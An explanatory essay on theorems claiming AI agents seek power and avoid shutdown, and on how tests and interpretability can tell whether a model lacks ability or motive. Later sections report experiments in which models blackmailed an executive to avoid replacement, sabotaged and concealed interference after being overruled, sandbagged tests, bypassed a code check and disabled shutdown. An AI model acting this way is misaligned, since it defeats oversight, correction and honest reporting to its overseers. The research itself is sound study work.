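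The other main result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent eventually settles into one state or a repeating cycle of states. When two collections of these states and cycles are comparable, the larger one contains the best option for most reward functions. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it if they could settle in several other places. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost stays on one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of cycles. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them are very different from the game's own scoring.

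For example, suppose the agent must end up in shutdown or in one of three other end states, and we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, one each. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this. Shutdown is best only if it gets the 4, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the other rewards. Shutdown is therefore best in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and the agent does better to avoid it in the other 18.

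The original theorem guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half the arrangements. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the guarantee for the crossroads to three-quarters. They added that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The theorem isn't true merely by definition, because gaining power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. If the rewards are random, the action that leads to less power is the better choice two-thirds of the time.

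Because an optimal policy takes account of every cost in the model, the theorem supports the claim that agents will pursue power, as well as the claim that power is useful to them. It does so only for agents that choose perfectly, always know what state they are in, and are equally likely to have any arrangement of a given set of rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some arrangements may be likelier than others. They also say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

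### Shutdown, Dreamland and shuffled goals

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about taking over. If some people say we could simply switch off a machine that tried to seize control, it is a good answer that an AI would resist shutdown. But this doesn't show that the machine would try to seize control, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also prefer to keep its options open.

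In the crossroads model, shutdown is one of the agent's own moves rather than something a person does to it, and the theorem shows that the agent usually has a better move. We could add a person who orders the agent to shut down, and let the agent obey or resist. If resistance always succeeds and leaves the agent free to choose among the other three end states, the same count applies, and 18 of the 24 arrangements favour resisting. Successful resistance would already be a serious loss of human control, so Thorstad's objection is weaker than it first appears. But avoiding shutdown is still far short of controlling humanity, and the theorem doesn't measure the gap between the two.

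In his next objection, he imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the agent has more options inside it than anywhere else, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

In terms of the earlier count, let nine harmless end states replace shutdown, so that there are twelve end states with twelve different rewards. The best reward falls on one of the three outside states in only 3/12, or a quarter, of the arrangements. In general, if there are *n* harmless end states, the share of arrangements that favour staying out of Dreamland is

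$$\frac{3}{3+n}$$

The share is 75 per cent with one such state, 25 per cent with nine, and 1 per cent with 297.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two replies to this, both unattractive. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy remedy for the danger. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, and would value all such states equally. If all nine harmless states share a single reward, the count goes back to 6 in 24. But then the answer depends on which differences between states the agent cares about, and we cannot learn that by counting states.

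The second reply is clearly right. An agent that wants coffee or paper clips will find neither in Dreamland, however many rooms there are. Defenders can add that the outside world contains far more of what people are likely to ask AI systems for. This is a good reason to expect such systems to stay out of Dreamland, but it depends on what we know about the goals people give to machines and has little to do with what is true for most reward functions.

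Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling itself. An agent acts on the goal it has, and what it would have done with the same rewards in another order does not affect its choice. The shuffled goals matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle these values, one of the three crimes comes out best in 18 of the 24 arrangements. But this does not mean that he was ever close to committing a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

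This is the most damaging objection, because it applies to any argument that bases a forecast on a count of possible goals. Training does not select a system's goals at random, just as Thorstad's upbringing presumably did not select his at random. But he goes further and suggests that a superintelligent system would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That conclusion depends on the system caring about humanity.

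### What follows if an agent's desires are random?

Defenders sometimes reply that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should treat them as random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants this for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. He draws the numbers independently, with the same average for every outcome and no tendency to be high rather than low.

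Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes whether power is useful from whether an agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and because he might fail. He also warns against making the usefulness of power true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, it can never be unhelpful to have, but the same is true of free birthday candles.

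Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. For example, if it has to choose between gathering resources and dancing the Macarena, it is equally likely to prefer either, given that we don't yet know its desires.

This conflicts with the ordinary intuition about the coffee robot because of how Gallow describes outcomes. For Russell's robot, a delivered cup is worth 1 whether or not the off switch still works, so anything that makes delivery more likely is worth doing. Gallow treats coffee with a working switch and coffee with a broken one as different outcomes and draws a separate value for each. Sia is as likely to prefer a working switch as a broken one, so on average it gains nothing by breaking the switch. His method therefore leaves out much of what makes a means useful, namely that an end has roughly the same value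 however the agent reaches it.

Gallow makes this choice because an agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources, and he thinks we shouldn't rule this out by assumption. But people mostly want AI systems to produce particular results, and a system that cared about those results and little else would be much more like Russell's robot than like Sia. Gallow's theorem is sound, but we can learn little from it about such a system.

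Even with these assumptions, Gallow finds three biases. When Sia has more than two options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An option's expected value varies more from one set of random desires to another if the option has fewer likely outcomes. In the simplest version of the model, this variation is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

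where *P<sub>A</sub>*(*W*) is the probability that option *A* leads to outcome *W*. For a certain outcome the figure is 1, and for the toss of a coin it is √0.5, or about 0.71. Options that vary more are more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. The effect is fairly small. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances that Sia will choose each of three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

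Sia is also more likely than not to preserve its desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will take the first prize. Changing is best only if Sia values that outcome more than both of the outcomes available if it keeps its desires. If all three values are drawn at random from the same range, this happens one time in three. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of bias, and Gallow considers it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

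The last bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose ten prizes come up on ten successive days, and each day Sia can take the prize and end the game, or wait. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so there is a 90 per cent chance that Sia will wait on the first day. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a wish to survive. In another of his games, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it faces the same choice again. If its desires are random, Sia is likely to play, because many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one takes the safe option at once.

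The example also shows how strange random desires are. An agent with a job to finish tomorrow would not risk its life just for the chance to make more decisions. One reader of Gallow's work argued that most random goals would make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what agents with random desires would do in such a game.

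Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. He finds a little support for the claim that AI systems will pursue power, but none for the claim that they will pursue it catastrophically. The biases he identifies may make extinction more likely, but none makes it likely. Similarly, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say 500,000,000.

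### When more power is always better

Tarsney answers Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He too imagines an agent with random goals, but he defines power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that any set of values is possible, and that the agent cares about something. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he does not assume that the agent receives rewards at each step.

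In the simplest case, one position offers the agent every lottery that another does, and at least one more. Suppose going left leads to tea, and going right leads to a choice of tea or coffee. An agent that prefers coffee goes right. An agent that prefers tea can get it either way, so it picks a direction at random. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent goes right 75 per cent of the time.

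Tarsney can prove more if a position improves the agent's chances of getting whichever outcome it wants, as having money often does. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Without money, an agent can give any one of them a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. With money, it can raise the chance of its chosen outcome to 80 per cent. Any agent that is not indifferent among the three will prefer to have the money.

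It will also run some risk to get it. Suppose that only one of the outcomes has any value to the agent, and that trying to get the money has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster worth 0. It should try if

$$0.8\,(1-p) > 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.375$$

This partly answers Gallow's remark about birthday candles. Tarsney's results show that power is useful and that the agent will pursue it in the cases they cover, including some where it must take a risk to gain power.

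But those cases may be uncommon, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney allows for this by treating two sets of lotteries as equal if they differ only in which outcome goes with which probability. He then proves, however, that no ranking of every possible position by power could correctly predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and make the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others 1/6.

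| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and three worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one thing it dislikes, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one thing it likes. We cannot predict which position a random agent will choose unless we know which kind is more common.

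The problem largely disappears near absolute power, so Tarsney expects the argument to be most predictive for an AI far ahead of its rivals. Both agents in the table would value absolute power at 1, because each could bring about an outcome it finds perfect.

Tarsney allows that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, but Tarsney has not worked out when this makes it useful to disempower others. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. His results therefore don't show that AI systems will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, although his remarks on absolute power suggest when doing so would be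 most tempting.

### Goals that fit the training

Designers choose rewards for a purpose, so a more realistic theorem would start from what training does. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, suppose that training gives an agent a goal, and ask which goals the agent could have, given its training. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, reaching the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible.

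They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states it has never visited. Changing the rewards of these states has no effect on how well a goal fits the training, so the rewards can go to them in any order and the goal remains training-compatible. Suppose the agent can reach *n* states to which it could keep returning. For any arrangement that makes shutdown best, we can exchange the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of these *n* states, and shutdown is no longer best. At least

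$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the training-compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states this is 75 per cent, as at the crossroads, and with nine it is 90 per cent.

In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. A state counts towards *n* only if the agent values the future enough for its expected discounted visits to that state to total more than one. If the agent can reach a state on its third step and then stay there, the discounted number of visits is *γ*²/(1 − *γ*), which is 8.1 when *γ* is 0.9 but 0.5 when *γ* is 0.5. A more patient agent therefore has more reasons to avoid shutdown.

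This theorem is more relevant to whether AI systems will pursue power, because it concerns agents that have behaved perfectly in training. But its assumptions are still very strong, as Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge. The agent must be equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training, and it must be unable to get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Together, these assumptions mean that training teaches the agent nothing about the states it is now choosing among.

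CoinRun, which they use as an illustration, is evidence against that picture. If the agent's goal had been chosen at random from all those that fitted its training, moving the coin should have produced all sorts of behaviour, perhaps including standing still in a corner. Instead the agent usually ran to the right-hand end, as it had in training, so the goal it had learned was wrong but far from random. An agent that had learned to accept shutdown in a thousand familiar settings might likewise accept it in an unfamiliar one, or it might have learned something slightly different that fails there, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

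Turner has also become more critical of his earlier work. His 2022 paper with Tadepalli replaced the assumption that agents choose perfectly with a weaker one, which they call retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing the goal it is given can easily change what it chooses. The paper covers, for example, agents that settle for a good enough result and some kinds of trained agent. Turner has since said that the 2021 paper is seriously mistaken in treating reward as what a trained agent tries to get, and that its focus on optimal policies is misleading for work on alignment. He still thinks the 2022 results are informative about agents that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds a plan will produce.

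Retargetability is more useful than optimality because it applies to imperfect systems, but Thorstad's objection to shuffling still applies. For example, a taxi is highly retargetable, but we can't predict where it will go without knowing where its passengers ask to go.

### What defenders can still say

The defenders' best answer is to stop relying on random goals, as Joseph Carlsmith does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that systems with flawed objectives will by default have incentives to seek power if they can make plans and understand their situation well enough to see how power would help them achieve those objectives. How often training produces flawed objectives is a separate question, which requires evidence about training. Carlsmith grants that it might not be very hard to train systems not to seek power if engineers actively try to, whereas human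 evolution involved no such effort.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could make the problem worse. A system with a flawed but far-reaching goal might realise that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour. It would then behave well during training and receive high rewards, which would reinforce the flawed goal. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly.

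If this is right, Thorstad can't assume that good behaviour in training is a sign of good values. But a system that behaves well because it cares about people would earn the same high rewards as one that only pretends to care, so the rewards don't favour the pretence. Something else would have to make flawed goals common. For example, they might be simpler for a network to learn, or supervisors might sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake.

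Defenders can also object to how Thorstad states catastrophic pursuit. He asks whether a wide range of agents would go that far, but one successful agent could be enough. Relatedly, Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Even a much lower figure could matter if companies build many such systems. Suppose they build 20, each with a 5 per cent chance of having goals that would lead it to disempower humanity. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one has such goals is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If all 20 come from the same training method, and either all of them have such goals or none do, the probability is still 5 per cent.

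This is a good answer, but it depends on the 5 per cent figure, which none of the theorems establishes. Although having 20 systems makes it more likely that at least one has dangerous goals, that one may face 19 rivals of similar strength, some of them on our side. It would then be much further from the near-absolute power that Tarsney thinks most agents would find attractive.

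## Why behaviour alone may not show whether a system lacks the ability or the wish

No theorem establishes how often trained systems will have dangerous goals, and observing their behaviour may not show this either, because the same behaviour can have very different causes. A system that never seizes resources may be unable to, may not want to, or may be waiting for a better chance, like Bostrom's AI that cooperates with people only while cooperation yields more digits of pi.

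Bad behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A system that seizes resources may want power, or it may have misread an ambiguous instruction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post about investigating AI misbehaviour, calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intentions, and a mistake if it did not realise. It describes an experiment that produced the same bad payment both ways. The researchers told one model to secretly divert money to an address one letter different from a friend's. For the other model, they edited everything it had read so that the wrong address appeared to be the friend's. Someone who saw only the transfers could not tell which model knew the address was wrong.

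Some real cases fall between a lack of ability and a lack of wish. Anthropic attributed several security incidents involving its model Claude partly to a tendency to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task.

### One behaviour, three explanations

More observation would not necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but their result applies equally to people watching machines. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into action, mistakes included. The agent's policy *π* is the complete list of what it does in every situation. An explanation fits the agent's behaviour if

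$$p(R) = \pi$$

For every policy *π* and every reward function, there is a planner (a rule for turning rewards into policies) that produces *π* from that reward. This is easy to prove, because one can always choose a planner that produces *π* whatever the reward is. So even an observer who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation could attribute any goal to it by also attributing the right kind of incompetence. Watching the agent in enough different environments could narrow down its goal if we knew that it always chose perfectly, but might not help if we didn't know that.

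Suppose an AI can either carry on with its task or take over another company's server, and it always carries on.

| Explanation | Value of carrying on | Value of taking the server | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to do its task and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest value |
| It wants the server and always chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Pick the lowest value |
| It has no goal | 0 | 0 | Always carry on |

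Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, the first explanation has little or no advantage over the others, though most people would choose it because it seems simplest. "Pick the lowest" is about as simple as "pick the highest", and swapping a 0 and a 1 adds no length. In general, reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The explanation with no goal is also among the simplest. It would be simple even for a chess grandmaster, because the rule could contain the whole search for winning moves without labelling winning as a goal.

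Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it would have to describe the agent's biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their goals and errors would have to include the size of that difference. People also disagree about what counts as an error.

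This part of the argument is open to question, because a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. Physicists could likewise treat every event in history as a starting condition and propose no laws of nature, yet a preference for simplicity has served them well. But even if the natural explanation is the simplest, its rivals are only slightly longer. On the usual weighting, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's initial probability, so an explanation three digits shorter than a rival is favoured over it by only 8 to 1.

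An AI might want to take over a server but leave it alone because it greatly underestimates its chance of succeeding. This is more believable than an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants. Such an AI could behave just like one that wants to do its task, but the difference in goals matters because engineers keep improving their systems. If they correct the AI's judgement without changing its goal, an AI that wanted to do its task will do it better, whereas one that wanted the server will take it.

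People often agree about one another's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We can safely make such an assumption when we say that Stockfish is trying to win, because its designers wrote down the goal. The assumption is riskier for a large trained network, because its mistakes may be unlike ours.

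### What a test of ability can show

Measuring capability has the same difficulty as measuring motive, though it may seem easier. Capability is what a system can do if it tries, so we can infer a lack of ability from a failed test only if we assume that the system was trying.

Suppose an AI has never broken into a server in a year of ordinary use, and we want to know whether it could. A system that cannot break in would certainly have this record, and so would one that can but never would. The record therefore doesn't change the relative odds of these two explanations. It is evidence against the AI being a system that breaks in whenever it can, but not against it being one that is waiting to do so later.

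Now suppose we ask the AI to break into a copy of the server that is sealed off from the outside world. If it is able, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it is not, it succeeds by luck with probability 0.05. A success then favours "able" by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.05} = 18 \text{ to } 1$$

Suppose that an AI able to do a task fails a test of it 10 per cent of the time when it does its best, and that an AI unable to do the task fails 95 per cent of the time. If we begin with even odds, a pass should make us about 95 per cent sure that the AI is able. A failure favours "unable" by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5 to 1, provided that the AI did its best.

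If an able system holds back with probability *h*, and always fails when it does, its chance of success falls to 0.9(1 − *h*). The two results then have the following weights.

| Chance that an able system holds back | Success favours "able" by | Failure favours "unable" by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

At *h* = 0.5, a success is still good evidence, but a failure is very weak evidence. Repeating the test does not help if the same system holds back every time. The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, for an unable system and just over 0.5 for an able one. Ten failures therefore favour "unable" by only 1.2 to 1, which is less than a single failure does, because an unable system has a fair chance of succeeding by luck at least once in ten attempts.

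When an AI breaks into a system because we asked it to, we learn little about whether it wished to. Holding back doesn't prove that a system is hiding something, either. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the language model DeepSeek R1 sometimes did badly on a test because its documentation described what would happen if it scored too well, and the model took this as an instruction to score low.

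### Getting a system to do its best

The simplest remedy is to try to draw out the system's best performance by rewording the request, offering hints or training it briefly on the task. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried these methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where "sandbagging" means concealing one's true ability. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a hidden password, and a second team had to find those two.

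At first the investigators could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They said they were confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. It had learned to imitate a weaker model, including the kind of mistakes that model made. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it.

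Training worked much better at restoring the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Suppose that 5 per cent of models sandbag, and that a demonstration improves all of those and a quarter of the honest ones. A model that improves then has only a 17 per cent chance of having sandbagged:

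$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.25} \approx 0.17$$

This may not matter for deciding how dangerous a model could be, since the restored score is what counts. The method has other limits. Demonstrations of one task did not reveal a model's hidden ability on another. The investigators also took their demonstrations from a stronger model, which won't be available when testing the strongest one. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own.

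### Changing the incentive and the instructions

To learn what a system wants, researchers can keep the task the same and change what the system stands to gain. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, recommend studying the effects of such changes in preference to the overall rate of bad behaviour. Suppose a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than an old one. The new model may care less about surviving, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. A model that cares about surviving should interfere more when doing so would prevent the shutdown than when it would make no difference.

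Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built 11 scenarios in which they could change 12 features independently. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They measured each feature's effect by the change in the odds, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts roughly the same as a rise from 33 to 50 per cent, because both roughly double the odds. Across 23 models, features that altered the incentive had about as much effect as features that did not, such as an instruction to consult people.

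*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a simpler example. Researchers told the model Kimi K2 Thinking to save a small change to some software, but a checking program would not accept the change until the model had fixed many old errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. When the researchers asked it what someone else should do in the same position, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it had apparently not misunderstood the job. They also let it choose a narrower review, which could have hidden what it had done, but it was no more likely to choose one after cheating.

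Comparisons like these can mislead if researchers have searched for a scenario that produces bad behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time in every scenario. The researchers write 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model, and run each 20 times. There is a 79 per cent chance that the model will misbehave in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of 15 per cent or higher. If they keep that version, remove the threat and run it again, they should expect the rate to fall back to 5 per cent, and may wrongly conclude that the threat was the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They had to adjust their own scenarios to get any bad behaviour, but they tested the adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

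It can also be hard to tell which motive a change to the scenario has affected. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, asked a model to improve a letter to investors and let it discover that the company's main client was using the product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed this, or raised concerns about it, 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 35 per cent when they removed the ethical content from the documents, and to about 3 per cent when they removed several possible motives at once. Ethics seemed to matter most, but the model also seemed concerned about people with money at stake. When they changed who would receive the letter, it spoke up 88 per cent of the time to the company's board and only 23 per cent of the time to a regulator. A passage about human rights abuses can raise both ethical and financial concerns, so removing it may not isolate the effect of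 ethics.

One of the main results in AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* is similarly hard to interpret. Models took actions such as suppressing messages more often when their goals conflicted with people's. The paper says that the models may have been pursuing their goals against people, or the conflict may just have drawn the models' attention to the opportunity to act this way.

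Researchers can also make the instructions clearer. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a scenario in which the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model had disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish its work. When the researchers told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that resistance varied with how clear the instruction was and where it appeared.

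This is good evidence that the model had no overriding wish to stay on, but it does not rule out a weaker one. A clear order might outweigh a reason to resist without removing it, as a large enough penalty would in Russell's coffee example. Researchers could test this by making the unfinished task more important while keeping the order equally clear.

### Looking inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, so evidence from inside a system could in principle be better at showing whether it lacks the ability or the wish. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model navigating a grid to reach a target. The researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the target's from its internal activity, along with some of the steps it was planning. The model's moves were broadly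 consistent with the map.

This makes it more plausible that the model was heading for the target rather than repeating a memorised route. But a system can represent a target without wanting to reach it, as a travel agent does when planning someone else's trip. To identify a motive, we need to know which part of the network makes its contents count in favour of an action.

Detectors can also respond to the wrong thing. In the sandbagging contest, a simple deception detector that read the models' internal activity identified one of the sandbagging models, but it also falsely flagged models that the other team had trained to use too many double negatives. Nobody has a set of models with known natural motives for calibrating such tools. Anthropic instead scores them on whether they help predict how a particular edit to a model's instructions will change its behaviour. This is a sensible standard,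 but it tests how well a tool predicts behaviour, and two opposite accounts of a system's goal and planner can predict the same behaviour.

A system may also realise that it is being tested, and Anthropic warns that a model may then act differently. Gemini models have sometimes recognised a test for a particular bad action and taken that action on purpose, although one would expect them to behave better. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, therefore put much of their effort into making scenarios less contrived. In the investor experiment, the model behaved almost identically whether or not it remarked that it might be in a test, though a model could notice without saying so.

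### Is it enough to know what a system tends to do?

Some researchers prefer to leave motives out of the analysis. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) does not infer intentions or drives from what a model writes. It examines whether people can make the model produce a certain kind of output, whether monitors can detect that output, and whether engineers can make it rarer. To predict how often its assistant will delete files next month, a company needs to estimate the assistant's propensity to delete them but doesn't need a theory of why it does so.

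Propensities can also be measured with some precision. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The average winnings are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the middle option is best. A system that is too cautious will take the 10 dollars, and one that is too reckless will gamble on the 500. They model the chance of choosing correctly as

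$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where *θ* is the system's aversion to risk, *b<sub>l</sub>* and *b<sub>u</sub>* are the lowest and highest levels that suit the question, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number *a* sets how sharply performance falls off at the limits, and *A* makes the highest value 1. More capability never hurts in the standard model of test performance, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak.

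The researchers used easy questions so that most errors would come from a system's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. Tendencies estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with capabilities gave the best predictions. These results support the reply, at least where the new tasks resemble the old ones.

If a system behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 3 times in 10,000, but only in situations like the tests. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 post, describes several motives that would produce the same behaviour in training. A system might want high scores for their own sake, or it might want long-term power and seek high scores so that its developers will release it. It might also have a collection of habits that happen to score well. After release,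 the system that wants power could try to disable its monitors, while the one with habits would probably have no competent plan to do so. *From personas to intentions* notes that two systems may differ only in rare cases, which could be the ones that matter most.

Greater capability creates the same problem even if the situation doesn't change. In the version of the coffee example where a failed attempt gets the robot switched off, the robot tries to disable its switch only if its chance of success is above 97 per cent. Tests at every level up to 96 per cent would show perfect obedience and give no sign that this would change. But a tester who knew the robot's goal and the penalty for failure could work out the threshold in advance.

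Defenders of propensities could answer that this only shows the need for more detailed descriptions of them. These would cover how a system's behaviour depends on its incentives and its chance of success, which Järviniemi and colleagues have begun to measure. Such a propensity is close to what *If we had a misalignment warning shot* means by a motive, which is a simple factor that helps to explain behaviour in many different contexts. As long as the system stays the same, we don't need to decide whether it wants the server and chooses badly or wants to do its task and chooses well, because either way we would predict that it will leave the server alone. But we do need to decide before its developers train a more capable version, since the training might correct its choices without changing its goal.

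## What experiments on current models show about capability and motive

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which a language model could finish its task, or protect itself, by breaking a rule or harming someone. They can change the model's incentives, the information it has, or which model they test, and see whether the behaviour depends on ability or on something else. These experiments can't establish a model's ultimate goals, because different goals can produce the same behaviour.

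### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

The best-known of these experiments comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, did so in 96 per cent of runs.

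The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In a post partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), they say that models from every major provider showed "at least some willingness" to do harm of this kind. They attribute this willingness to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

The best evidence for a motive in the blackmail experiments is that the models almost never blackmailed anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. We would expect this of a system protecting itself or its goal. But the scenario left the model few other ways to stop the replacement. It also reads like a thriller, in which a secret that turns up early is sure to matter later. A model that learned from human writing might blackmail the executive because such stories usually continue that way.

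One result counts against the idea that the models were just playing along with a test. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This evidence is limited because the researchers did not assign runs to these groups, so something else about a run might have led the model both to take the situation seriously and to make the threat.

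*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), followed up this work with newer models. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Anthropic's newer models are much more capable than Opus 4, so a capable model need not behave as Opus 4 did. However, the scenario is now famous, so a new model may recognise it.

In one of the new scenarios, a model works as a research assistant on a project to reduce an AI model's ability to report on its own states. The assistant has objected that this is bad for the AI, and the project leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one run it reported that everything had gone to plan, and admitted the interference only when the leader asked it direct questions.

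A concern for another system's welfare, which sounds harmless, was apparently enough to make Gemini deceive the people in charge. It was not trying to gain power for its own sake or to survive. A less troubling explanation is that it was staying in character, since the researchers' background material described the assistant as someone who had already raised these objections and had become the team's technical leader in practice. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, but this seems to have made little difference. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

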